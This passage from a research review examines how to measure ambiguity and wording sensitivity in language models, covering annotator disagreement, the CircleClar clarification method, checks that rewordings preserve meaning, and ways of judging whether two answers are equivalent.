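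Zuo and colleagues also trained small models on the human labels, with and without the ones their own annotators had rejected. Removing the rejected labels made the models worse at predicting how 100 crowdworkers would label other pairs. This may be because some rejected labels were legitimate or because crowdworkers make the same mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show which.

Whether ambiguous items have more labeling errors depends on how error is defined. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the VariErr data under two definitions. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times higher on ambiguous pairs, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. People who disagreed about an ambiguous pair therefore tended to stand by their choices, which is a good reason not to treat the majority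 label as the only valid one. The ninefold figure is partly circular, though, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations to identify which pairs were ambiguous.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes more from stable differences between annotators than from difficult items. They concede that two annotators may also agree regularly because both use the same bad shortcut. With only four annotators, it is hard to tell a way of reading from a personal habit.

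Poor instructions and careless work can also look like ambiguity. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes instructions that don't settle the label from data that lack the necessary information. Better instructions can fix only the first problem. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot on about 50 items, run to find gaps in the rules before five annotators did the main work. It argues that the remaining disagreement doesn't come from unclear rules, because all five annotators chose different labels from one another on only about 1 percent of items. This is weak evidence, since an unclear rule is more likely to split annotators into two groups than into five.

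The pattern of disagreement over time is more informative. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) covers political text in Setswana, a southern African language. In every batch, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which fits how indirectly such texts express criticism. All kinds of confusion increased in later batches, which looks more like declining care than ambiguity. *CEI* (2026) used response times and self-contradictions to catch careless answers. It treated low agreement as a reason for expert review, not as an error, and a trained reviewer examined 47 of its 300 scenarios.

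Annotators may also disagree because a question has more than one valid answer. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three annotators to describe the main toxic implication of each Reddit comment, though a comment can have several. The annotators then reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments. Their original answers had matched on 34 to 82 percent of these comments, depending on the aspect described. After they corrected slips and accepted different answers that were all valid, agreement was at least 72 percent for every aspect. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to defensible differences of interpretation, but they may have been lenient because they were judging their own answers.

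Agreement among annotators, like agreement among a model's repeated answers, doesn't prove that an item has only one valid answer.

### What a clarification has to do

A language model can propose readings much faster than people can, but its proposals need checking. In 2023, crowdworkers judged GPT-4's clarifications correct for 32 percent of the AmbiEnt examples they examined, compared with about 90 percent for the annotators' clarifications. Models sometimes stated the conclusion without resolving the ambiguity. For "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT only added that he therefore does, or does not, follow his dreams.

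Tang and colleagues define a valid clarification by three conditions. It must have exactly one right answer (uniqueness), as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?" does. That answer must also be right for the original question (faithfulness), which rules out "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film?" Two clarifications with the same answer count as the same (answer equivalence), even if only one of them calls the snake Kaa.

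They then put all clarifications with the same answer into one class and prove that the classes match the valid answers one to one. Each class has a single answer by uniqueness, and that answer is valid for the original question by faithfulness. Two classes can't share an answer, because answer equivalence would have merged them. Every valid answer has a class, because the proof assumes that each has at least one clarification. The result follows mostly from the definitions, but it suggests a practical test. If someone turns a valid answer into a clarification and then answers the clarification, they should get the original answer back.

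Clarifications are matched with answers, not meanings, so if one actor had voiced the snake in both films, the two readings would count as one. A clarification may even be about a different subject. Sterling Holloway also voiced Winnie the Pooh in Disney's 1966 film, so a question about that role meets all three conditions as a clarification of the snake question.

The conditions also treat questions with several valid answers as ambiguous. "Name one component of the fire triangle" has three valid answers (oxygen, heat and fuel), while "Which component of the fire triangle makes up about a fifth of the air?" has only one, oxygen. Both are clear, so the number of valid answers doesn't show whether it would help to ask what the user meant.

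Tang and colleagues define a question's world ambiguity as the number of valid answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers a given model can produce. To measure model ambiguity on AmbigQA, they asked each model the annotators' clarified questions ten times each. They counted an answer as one the model could produce if at least 90 percent of its replies agreed with the annotators. Larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of producing them all.

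### The CircleClar algorithm

CircleClar, the method that Tang and colleagues built on this correspondence, estimates which valid answers a model can produce. For factual questions, it has four steps:

1. Ask the model six times to list every plausible answer to the original question, and merge answers that mean the same.
2. For each answer on the merged list, have the model write a clarification to which it is the only right answer. The prompt forbids putting the answer into the clarification unless the original question already contains it.
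3. Ask the model the clarification ten times, without showing it the original question.
4. Keep the answer if it is the most frequent reply and makes up at least 60 percent of the replies.

Suppose a model lists Sterling Holloway, Scarlett Johansson and Bill Murray as answers. Murray voiced the bear in the 2016 film, but the model might write a clarification for him about the snake in that film. If it then answers "Scarlett Johansson" every time, CircleClar drops Murray from the list.

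Tang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the 100 questions in AmbigQA-HQ and 96 requests from AMBROSIA, a collection of ambiguous requests for database queries. They compared it mainly with input clarification ensembling (ICE), which writes clarifications directly from the question and pools the resulting answers. The table gives precision and recall in percent, measured against the valid answers each model can produce.

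| Dataset | Model | CircleClar: precision / recall | ICE: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA-HQ | Qwen3-4B | 64 / 80 | 40 / 84 |
| AmbigQA-HQ | Qwen3-30B | 73 / 74 | 55 / 75 |
| AmbigQA-HQ | GPT-5.4-mini | 82 / 75 | 69 / 76 |
| AmbigQA-HQ | GPT-5.5 | 81 / 68 | 79 / 85 |
| AmbigQA | Qwen3-4B | 49 / 82 | 33 / 88 |
| AmbigQA | Qwen3-30B | 48 / 75 | 40 / 85 |
| AmbigQA | GPT-5.4-mini | 51 / 71 | 57 / 78 |
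| AmbigQA | GPT-5.5 | 58 / 61 | 62 / 83 |
| AMBROSIA | Qwen3-4B | 52 / 43 | 54 / 47 |
| AMBROSIA | Qwen3-30B | 59 / 61 | 44 / 53 |
| AMBROSIA | GPT-5.4-mini | 60 / 68 | 50 / 52 |
| AMBROSIA | GPT-5.5 | 58 / 54 | 47 / 62 |

CircleClar had the best average F1 in seven of the twelve cases. ICE did better with GPT-5.5 on both sets of factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini on AmbigQA, and with Qwen3-4B on AMBROSIA. With GPT-5.5 on AMBROSIA, asking once for a list of answers had an F1 of 52 percent, against 49 percent for CircleClar.

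The losses with GPT-5.5 on factual questions come mainly from low recall. Steps 2 to 4 can only remove answers, so CircleClar can't recover answers the model leaves out in step 1. Smaller models list more wrong answers, so the later steps have more to remove and precision rises more than it does with GPT-5.5.

Tang and colleagues gave ICE an advantage in the comparison by tuning its cutoff for each model and dataset to maximize its F1, while CircleClar used the same cutoff throughout. However, the answer key came from a procedure much like CircleClar's steps 3 and 4, with the same LLM judge deciding which answers matched. An error by the judge could therefore affect both the key and CircleClar's output, and go unnoticed.

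On 100 AmbigQA questions with a single right answer, CircleClar had the highest F1 for three of the four models and was slightly below the highest for GPT-5.5. Its results on ambiguous questions therefore don't come from finding several answers to every question.

Tang and colleagues also used the number of answers that CircleClar keeps to decide whether a model should abstain, answer or ask a clarifying question. In most cases, this produced the response that their rule prescribes more often than prompting the model to choose directly did. Adding the rule to the prompt brought little consistent improvement, so the explicit list of answers seems to matter. A list can have the right number of answers even if some of them are wrong. When the answers also had to be correct, CircleClar was generally the best of the methods that produce lists on AmbigQA-HQ, but results on the original AmbigQA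 were mixed.

The grading follows the same rule, so a model that can answer only for the 2016 film loses credit if it asks which film the user means.

### Wrong answers that survive the cycle

A wrong answer can pass every step of CircleClar if the model gives it consistently. For example, Gemma 3 27B could list "The Gangster", its apparently wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first movie, write the clarification "In which film did Walter Matthau first appear on screen?" and give the same answer ten times out of ten. Raising the cutoff wouldn't help, because it would remove inconsistent answers but keep the most consistent errors. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a confident error is hard to distinguish from knowledge using only the model's outputs.

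Their scores don't show how often this happens. CircleClar's precision with GPT-5.5 on AmbigQA-HQ is 81 percent. Stable errors may explain some of the shortfall, but some of it may be right answers that met the 60 percent cutoff for keeping an answer but missed the 90 percent cutoff for the key.

A true belief can also be accepted as a valid answer when it answers a different question. AmbigQA's annotators rewrote "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?" to ask about the first woman to land one, which changes the question. A model could make the same change, name the right woman every time and keep her as a valid answer to the original question. Tang and colleagues say that clarifications with unrelated meanings don't arise in practice, because the model writes each one from both the question and the answer. Working from both offers little protection against a subtler change like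 this, since the annotators did so too.

Catching either kind of mistake takes evidence from outside the model. Someone has to check the answer against a reliable source and decide whether the original wording supports it. Lists of possible answers from several models, preferably excluding the one under test, can speed this up, because people are much better at judging a proposed answer than at finding every answer themselves.

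## Writing prompts and rewordings that keep the meaning

After establishing which answers are valid, an experimenter can reword the question and see whether the model's answers change. A change is evidence of wording sensitivity only if every version of the prompt specifies the same task. Many experiments don't meet this condition, either because the first prompt did not fully specify the task or because a rewording changed it.

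### Starting from a prompt that states the task

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from underspecified prompts. They used three datasets for classifying text by sentiment, news topic or emotion, and four of multiple-choice questions. For each dataset, they assembled 10 minimal prompts and 10 instructed ones. A minimal prompt for film reviews gives the review followed by "All in all, the film was" for the model to continue. An instructed prompt asks for the sentiment of the sentence and lists the two permitted labels. They tested five models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, without random sampling.

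On the multiple-choice questions, the spread in accuracy across prompts averaged 20 to 30 percentage points for minimal prompts and 2 to 3 points for instructed ones. Average accuracy rose by only about 3 points, so the instructions mainly made the results more consistent.

Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Pecher and colleagues took the label with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. After a minimal prompt such as "Considering everything, I think it is", a model may be likely to continue with the answer in words, which leaves very little probability for the letters A to D. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label probabilities after minimal prompts ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³¹, and they note that a choice among such small numbers is close to random. Every instructed prompt for these questions asked for the letter alone.

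Some of the minimal prompts also differed in meaning. In the emotion dataset, one ends with "The underlying emotion seems to be" and another with "Reading this, one might feel". Someone who describes stealing from a friend may feel guilt while the reader feels disgust, so the two prompts can have different correct answers.

Instructions did not always help. Instructed prompts did worse than minimal ones for every model on the news dataset, and for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B on all three classification datasets. In several of these cases the spread also grew. Most of the failures involved base models. Pecher and colleagues suspect that small or old models handle longer instructions poorly, or that some models had already seen the test data. Adding two worked examples per label reduced the spread most consistently. The study is good evidence for stating the task and the answer format before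 measuring sensitivity, but an instruction alone does not make a prompt stable.

For research on ambiguity, the base prompt should specify the task and the form of the answer but leave the ambiguity unresolved. The instruction "Reply with a name only" does this for the snake question, although it also stops a model from naming both actors. Adding the year of the film would remove the ambiguity being studied.

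Narrowing a prompt's meaning can also make its outputs more stable. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, built a program that rewrites prompts in more specific terms, and report that it cut the variance of quality scores on coding tasks by 40.7 percent. One of their examples replaces "Check the inputs", which could refer to data types or to logical validity, with "Validate function parameters". This rewording clarifies the instruction, so the variance may have fallen because a possible reading was removed, and the result does not show how sensitive the model was to wording.

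### Kinds of rewording

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a software library with 68 kinds of edit to prompts, from doubled spaces to complete rewrites by a language model. The table applies six broad kinds to the snake question and shows one way each can change the meaning.

| Kind | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "WHO VOICED THE SNAKE IN THE JUNGLE BOOK?" | Seldom changes meaning, but capitals hide where the title begins |
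| Typing errors | "Who voiced the snkae in The Jungle Book?" | A slip can produce a different word, such as "snack" |
| Synonyms | "Who played the snake in The Jungle Book?" | "Played" may suggest an actor on screen |
| Syntax | "In The Jungle Book, who voiced the snake?" | Moving a phrase can change what it describes |
| Tone | "Any idea who did the snake's voice in The Jungle Book?" | "No" becomes a possible answer |
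| Framing | "I love old Disney cartoons. Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" | The added sentence points to the 1967 film |

Framing is the riskiest kind for research on ambiguity, because it adds information that can favor one reading. Formatting is usually the safest.

A prompt with many typing errors may no longer convey the original task. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation on LLM Performance*, added errors at three levels of severity to 45 prompts from six benchmarks. Two team members compared each version with the original, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 88.3 percent of the prompts kept the original task at the lowest level, 76.7 percent at the middle level and 63.3 percent at the highest. A fall in accuracy at the highest level therefore comes partly from asking a different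 or unreadable question.

When they combined typing errors with grammar changes modeled on learners of English, the rates were slightly higher, at 91.7, 79.2 and 70.8 percent. A second alteration can't restore lost meaning, so the increase probably comes from the choice of prompts. The combined check used only 12 original prompts, each in many versions.

### Rewording an ambiguous sentence

Replacing "man" with "guy" in "The man saw the woman with the telescope" keeps both readings. Putting the sentence into the passive is harder, because the writer has to decide where the telescope goes:

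- "The woman with the telescope was seen by the man."
- "The woman was seen by the man with the telescope."

In the first version the woman has the telescope, and in the second the man has it. Each version keeps one reading of the original and excludes the other. If the prompt then asks who had the telescope, a model that answers "the woman" for the first version and "the man" for the second is right both times. But an experimenter who treats the two versions as equivalent would record the model as unstable.

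A rewording of an ambiguous prompt has to keep every reading. Most checks only test whether two texts mean the same thing, so a rater who has noticed just one reading can approve a rewording that loses the others. This problem is probably common in automatically written sets of rewordings, because language models tend to remove ambiguity when they paraphrase.

### Checking that the meaning survived

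The easiest check uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts. A program accepts a rewording if its embedding is close enough to the original's. This can fail badly. Xie and colleagues rewrote 12,000 instructions in five ways and called all five semantically equivalent, although one deliberately adds ambiguity through conditional clauses and hedges such as "roughly". The ambiguous rewrites moved the embeddings least, by about 0.07 on average. Typing errors and irregular spacing moved them most, by about 0.36. A cutoff between these two values would keep the rewrites that add ambiguity and discard misspelled ones that people can still read.

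Antonyms are a further difficulty because they often appear in similar contexts. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) describes an earlier study that questioned embedding checks by replacing words with their antonyms while trying to keep the embeddings as similar as possible.

A two-way entailment check uses a classifier to judge whether the original and the rewording each imply the other. Requiring both directions catches rewordings that drop a detail. For example, "Ann bought three red apples" implies "Ann bought three apples", but the reverse does not hold. The check works less well for questions, because they don't assert anything true or false. For the telescope sentence, the classifier may use only the reading that both versions share and accept a rewording that excludes the other reading.

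An LLM judge can apply a more detailed test. Faghih and colleagues asked theirs whether two questions were interchangeable and carried the same assumptions. Judges still make surprising mistakes. In one of Tran's published examples, "What is the capital of France" is reworded as a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge rated the two as having the same meaning. If one model both writes and judges the rewordings, it may also make the same error about a question's meaning in both steps.

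Human raters are the usual standard for judging whether a rewording keeps the meaning, but their answers depend on the question they are asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) recommends asking whether the changes preserve the meaning rather than whether the two texts are "similar", since people may call sentences similar even when they differ by one crucial word. Raters also disagree with each other. In *NLP Verification* (2024), one annotator judged that 88 percent of a language model's rewordings of medical text kept the original label, and a second judged that 74 percent did.

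*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well automatic filters reproduce human judgments for different kinds of rewording. Its system, AUGMENT, has a language model write up to five candidate rewordings of a given kind. Each candidate must follow the instruction, keep the meaning and sound like something a real user would write. Human annotators rated 4,452 candidates, all based on short passages from a test of gender bias. The table gives the filters' precision and recall against the annotators' judgments.

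| Kind of rewording | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| Different prepositions | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| African American English | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Synonyms | 66.6% | 90.6% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 42.6% | 72.4% |

The annotators had rejected more than half of the voice changes that passed the filters. The models often added synonyms, dropped content or restructured a sentence without changing its voice. Some rejected candidates may have kept the meaning but failed on style, so the precision figures do not directly measure changes in meaning. The figures may also be too high, because Chataigner and colleagues chose the filters' cutoffs to match human ratings as closely as possible.

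When no candidate passes, AUGMENT keeps the original sentence. This preserves the meaning, but it makes a model look less sensitive to wording than it is, because an unchanged prompt can't test for that.

Another approach ignores meaning and requires only that the right answer stay the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses this rule for 677 pairs of school mathematics problems. Of these, 341 change the characters' names and 336 change the format of the numbers, such as "60 percent" for "60%". The researchers discarded any pair in which the change made the problem ambiguous. The rule works well for arithmetic because anyone can solve both versions and compare the results.

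A rewording can keep the meaning of a text but change the right answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of a task that asks whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning of the passage but may change the right label. A rewording can also change the meaning without affecting a check of the answer. Adding "1967" to the snake question removes one of its readings, but "Sterling Holloway" is still a right answer, so a check against that answer alone would not detect the change.

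Comparing the full sets of valid answers would catch this, but only if someone already knows them. When people dispute which answers are valid, the rule can't settle the dispute because each person applies it using their own list. In the Pac-Man example, someone who accepts only 256 will approve a rewording that asks for the total number of levels, while someone who also accepts 21 will reject it. A partial remedy is to have different people independently list the answers to the original and to the rewording. But their lists may differ just because people miss answers, as AmbigQA's annotators often did.

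### The 38 percent figure

Morris and colleagues' study is an early warning about automatic rewording. It found that 38 percent of edits introduced grammatical errors, according to an automatic grammar checker. The rate was 50 percent for TextFooler and 32 percent for GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a text classifier makes a mistake. The 38 percent figure is easy to misread as the share of edits that changed the meaning.

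In the study, people rated their agreement that an edit preserved the meaning from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". The average ratings were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label for the review changed from positive to negative, which is reasonable because the edit made the wording more negative.

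These programs search for edits that change the classifier's output. Edits that change the meaning are more likely to do this, so the search tends to select rewordings that don't keep the meaning. The same concern applies to any program that searches for errors, including Yu and colleagues' rewording program.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by raising the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole sentences, and rejecting edits that the grammar checker flagged. Average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three datasets that people rated. The share of texts for which TextFooler could fool the classifier fell from 85–95 percent to 5–15 percent across five datasets. Much of the apparent fragility had depended on edits that people did not accept as faithful. The drop probably overstates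 how much, because strict limits also exclude some good synonyms.

A later paper, *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, reports that the grammar checker misses wrong verb forms, which the stricter program often introduces. The program's official rate of zero new grammatical errors is therefore too low.

The larger change since 2020 is that language models now rewrite whole sentences and can also judge the results. This has made fluent rewordings much easier to produce, but AUGMENT's results for synonyms and voice changes suggest that their quality depends heavily on the kind of rewording.

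### Negative controls

A judge that accepts every pair would give any set of rewordings a perfect score, even a terrible one. Negative controls are edits that should change the answer, and they test whether the judge can reject a pair. For the snake question, one control might ask who voiced the bear. If the judge accepts that as equivalent, its approval of other pairs is little evidence that they keep the meaning.

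Controls also give a rough estimate of how many bad rewordings the judge accepts. Suppose 20 of 100 rewordings change the meaning, and the judge accepts 15 percent of controls. If the bad rewordings are as easy to detect as the controls, about three will remain in the set.

Tran tested the perturber library this way, using Llama 3.3 70B to judge 313 pairs of original and edited texts, with three samples per pair. The mean same-meaning rate was 0.67 for edits meant to preserve the meaning and 0.15 for controls, which added hidden instructions or otherwise changed the task. The judge can therefore distinguish the two groups. The test also exposed two faults in the library, which Tran corrected.

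The 0.67 figure combines very different results. Changes of format, equivalent spellings of items such as dates, and spaces or quotation marks added at the ends all scored 1.00, while edits to whole words scored 0.74. Edits to individual characters and emotional appeals added before the text scored low. Tran considers these low scores unsurprising, since a message with an added appeal is arguably a different message. That explanation is reasonable, but it means some of the "intended rewordings" shouldn't count as rewordings in a study of wording sensitivity.

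Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, because a judge could score well by approving texts that are almost identical. The median change ranged from 13 percent for character edits to 52 percent for language model rewrites, so the judge was not just accepting near-copies. Embedding similarity would have been less useful here because it correlated with the judge's verdicts (0.57).

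The 313 pairs come from only six original texts, so the rates for particular edits are very uncertain. The controls are also fairly easy, because a hidden instruction is a large addition, while the dangerous changes in research on ambiguity may involve one word or the position of a phrase. Harder controls would remove one reading and keep another, as the passive versions of the telescope sentence do. People find subtle controls difficult too, as the crowdworkers did with AmbiEnt's decoys.

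### How much the best and worst wordings differ

Faghih and colleagues' *Same Question, Different Answers* is one of the more careful attempts to measure wording sensitivity with checked rewordings. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, following either a structural hint, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or inquisitive. A program discarded any that shared 80 percent or more of their words with the original. The rest had to pass both an LLM judge (also GPT-4.1-mini) and a two-way entailment check.

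Five annotators then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing. Their agreement with the automatic checks was 98.0 percent on TruthfulQA, 96.9 percent on SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6 percent on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 92.4 percent on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly under the original wording, under every wording (the worst case), and under at least one wording (the best case).

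| Model | SimpleQA: worst / original / best | TruthfulQA: worst / original / best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0 / 38.3 / 49.2 | 58.5 / 76.3 / 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 / 19.8 / 31.0 | 40.2 / 56.6 / 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.4 / 15.7 / 22.5 | 48.9 / 70.6 / 82.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 / 3.5 / 6.9 | 13.1 / 28.8 / 51.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.5 / 1.7 / 4.3 | 16.9 / 35.7 / 63.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 1.6 / 4.2 / 8.7 | 44.1 / 65.2 / 75.5 |

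GPT-4.1 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly under at least one wording, but a quarter under every wording. On TruthfulQA, the gap was 27 points for GPT-4.1 and 46 points for Qwen-3 4B. The gap depends on the number of rewordings as well as the model. Adding a wording can widen the gap but never narrow it, so figures from studies with different numbers of rewordings are not comparable.

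The mathematics results are less clear because the paper gives conflicting worst-case figures. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the best case is 96.5 percent, but the worst case is 70.0 percent in one table and 87.2 percent in another, so the gap could be 26.5 points or 9.3.

Faulty rewordings can widen the gap considerably, since one bad wording is enough to make a question fail in the worst case. GSM8K had an average of 8.4 rewordings per question. If the 7.6 percent of pairs on which annotators and filters disagreed were all faulty and spread at random, about half of the questions would have at least one bad rewording. The true effect should be smaller, because faults probably cluster in certain questions and some would not change the answer.

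The average scores also give reason to suspect that some rewordings changed the meaning. When Faghih and colleagues averaged GSM8K accuracy over all wordings, all 13 models, weak and strong alike, lost between 3 and 7 points. Qwen-3 0.6B fell from 62.7 to 58.3 percent, and GPT-4.1-mini from 94.9 to 89.6 percent. If a few percent of the rewordings had left out a number or a condition, every model would lose a similar amount. Real sensitivity to wording could also produce this pattern, but it would be surprising if the strongest models were as sensitive as the weakest.

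Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with stricter filters that required a second judge to agree. With GPT-5 as the second judge, human agreement rose to about 97.7 percent. The table shows how often the grade under the original wording differed from the most common grade across wordings.

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
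| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.8% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That holds for the weaker models, whose rates barely moved. For the three GPT-4 models, the rate fell by a quarter to a half with GPT-5 as the second judge, so a substantial part of their small apparent instability may have come from bad rewordings. They also report that the gap between best and worst cases remained large under both stricter filters, though they show this only in a chart. They did not repeat the test on the factual questions.

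Letting the Qwen-3 models reason at length before answering made them more consistent on average across the four benchmarks. On SimpleQA, however, it increased the rate of changed grades for four of the six models. For the largest, Qwen-3 32B, the rate rose from 15.0 to 20.5 percent.

Faghih and colleagues also tried to improve answers by having a model write several versions of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models answered more questions correctly, but mostly because they declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 percent, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

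The study's filters compare each rewording with the original question, but they don't test whether the original has only one reading. If it has two, the model may switch between them as the wording changes, even if every rewording is faithful. An answer key with one accepted answer would then count some of the model's right answers as errors.

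## Deciding whether two answers say the same thing

After collecting a model's answers to several wordings of a question, an experimenter has to decide which answers mean the same thing. The measured variation will be too high if the method separates equivalent answers, and too low if it merges answers that differ in meaning.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, distinguish the comparison of two answers from the formula, such as entropy, that turns all the comparisons into one score. They argue that the comparison is the weaker part, although most research has gone into the formula. When they put a better comparison into existing methods for detecting a model's errors, results improved in 120 of 126 tests, and the best version raised the mean AUROC from 0.68 to 0.76.

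### String matching

String matching counts two answers as the same if their characters match. Most programs first convert the text to lower case and remove punctuation. The method takes little compute and gives the same result each time it is run, but it counts "Sterling Holloway" and "It was Sterling Holloway" as different answers. It can also count answers with different meanings as the same. For example, two answers of *The Jungle Book* could refer to two different films with that title.

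A looser version uses F1 to score how many words two answers share. Suppose the reference answer is "Sterling Holloway" and a model replies "The voice of the snake was Sterling Holloway". Two of the reply's eight words match, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. "Sterling Hayden", a different actor, has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.5, so the wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

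Treating equivalent answers as different doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used exact matching on two sets of short factual questions, then repeated the analysis with an entailment model. For three models, ten sampled answers gave no better results than five with either method.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. The researchers switched off random sampling and graded the outputs both with conventional automatic rules and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the right answer and the model's reply.

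The rules differed by benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, a program picked the option the model gave the highest probability. For NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, the program scored answers by the words they shared. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, it simplified expressions and checked whether they were equal.

On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rules ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge. The rule here chose among the options by their probabilities instead of matching strings. Pecher and colleagues found that this choice can be close to random when a prompt doesn't ask for a letter.

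The table shows how similarly the templates ranked the models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column comes from a check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, rules | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same grade under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
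| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

The MATH results show that well-designed rules can be as stable as a judge when answers have a standard form.

The individual grades were much less stable than the averages, in which gains and losses cancel out. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, 24 of the 50 questions changed grade at least once. Some of these changes probably came from guessing. A model guessing at random among four options would keep the same grade 12 times in a row on only about 3 percent of questions. Gemma-2 was therefore not guessing on all of them, but it may have guessed on many of those that changed.

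The grade can also stay the same when the answer changes. A model that chooses B under one template and C under another gets the same grade if both are wrong. The 88 percent for SimpleQA probably includes many consistently wrong answers, since the model in that check, GPT-4.1-mini, answered only about 16 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly in Faghih and colleagues' tests.

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates barely affect whether answers are correct. Their evidence supports this for average scores, but the GPQA result is a clear exception for single questions. This conclusion also doesn't contradict Faghih and colleagues, who reworded the questions rather than the templates.

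### Embedding similarity

Programs usually compare the embeddings of two answers by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of two answers is 1 when the vectors representing them point in the same direction and close to 0 when their directions are unrelated. A program counts two answers as the same if their similarity is above a chosen cutoff.

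The method has trouble because reversing a statement may take only one word, while restating it can change nearly all of them. Suppose a model gives these ten answers to a question about the starting dose of a drug:

- "Start with 5 mg once daily" (four times)
- "The usual first dose is five milligrams a day" (four times)
- "Start with 50 mg once daily" (twice)

The first two say the same thing, so the correct grouping is eight answers against two, which has an entropy of 0.50 with natural logarithms. However, the first and third share five of their six words, while the first and second share none. Suppose the embedding similarity is 0.96 between the first and third and 0.80 between the other pairs. The result then depends on the cutoff:

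| Cutoff | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.96 | All three separate | 1.05 |
| Between 0.80 and 0.96 | "5 mg" with "50 mg"; "five milligrams" alone | 0.67 |
| Below 0.80 | All together | 0 |

No cutoff gives the right groups, because the wrong pair is more similar than the right one.

Embedding models often have this problem with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20 percent or 5 percent stake. The right answer was closer to the question in 54 percent of cases, where chance is 50. This test is harder than telling two doses apart, since the embedding has to reflect that 20 is more than 15, not just that 20 and 5 differ. Results also varied with the number's format, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B scoring 70 percent on percentages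 but 52 percent on four-digit integers.

Negation causes similar errors. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", but 0.98 to its own negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models failed a simple comparison of this kind.

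Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 embedding models on several kinds of change in meaning. They started with pairs of sentences that mean the same, such as "The snake bites the tiger" and "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". A program altered the meaning of one sentence but kept most of its wording, for example by swapping the roles to get "The tiger bites the snake". The table shows how often the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was.

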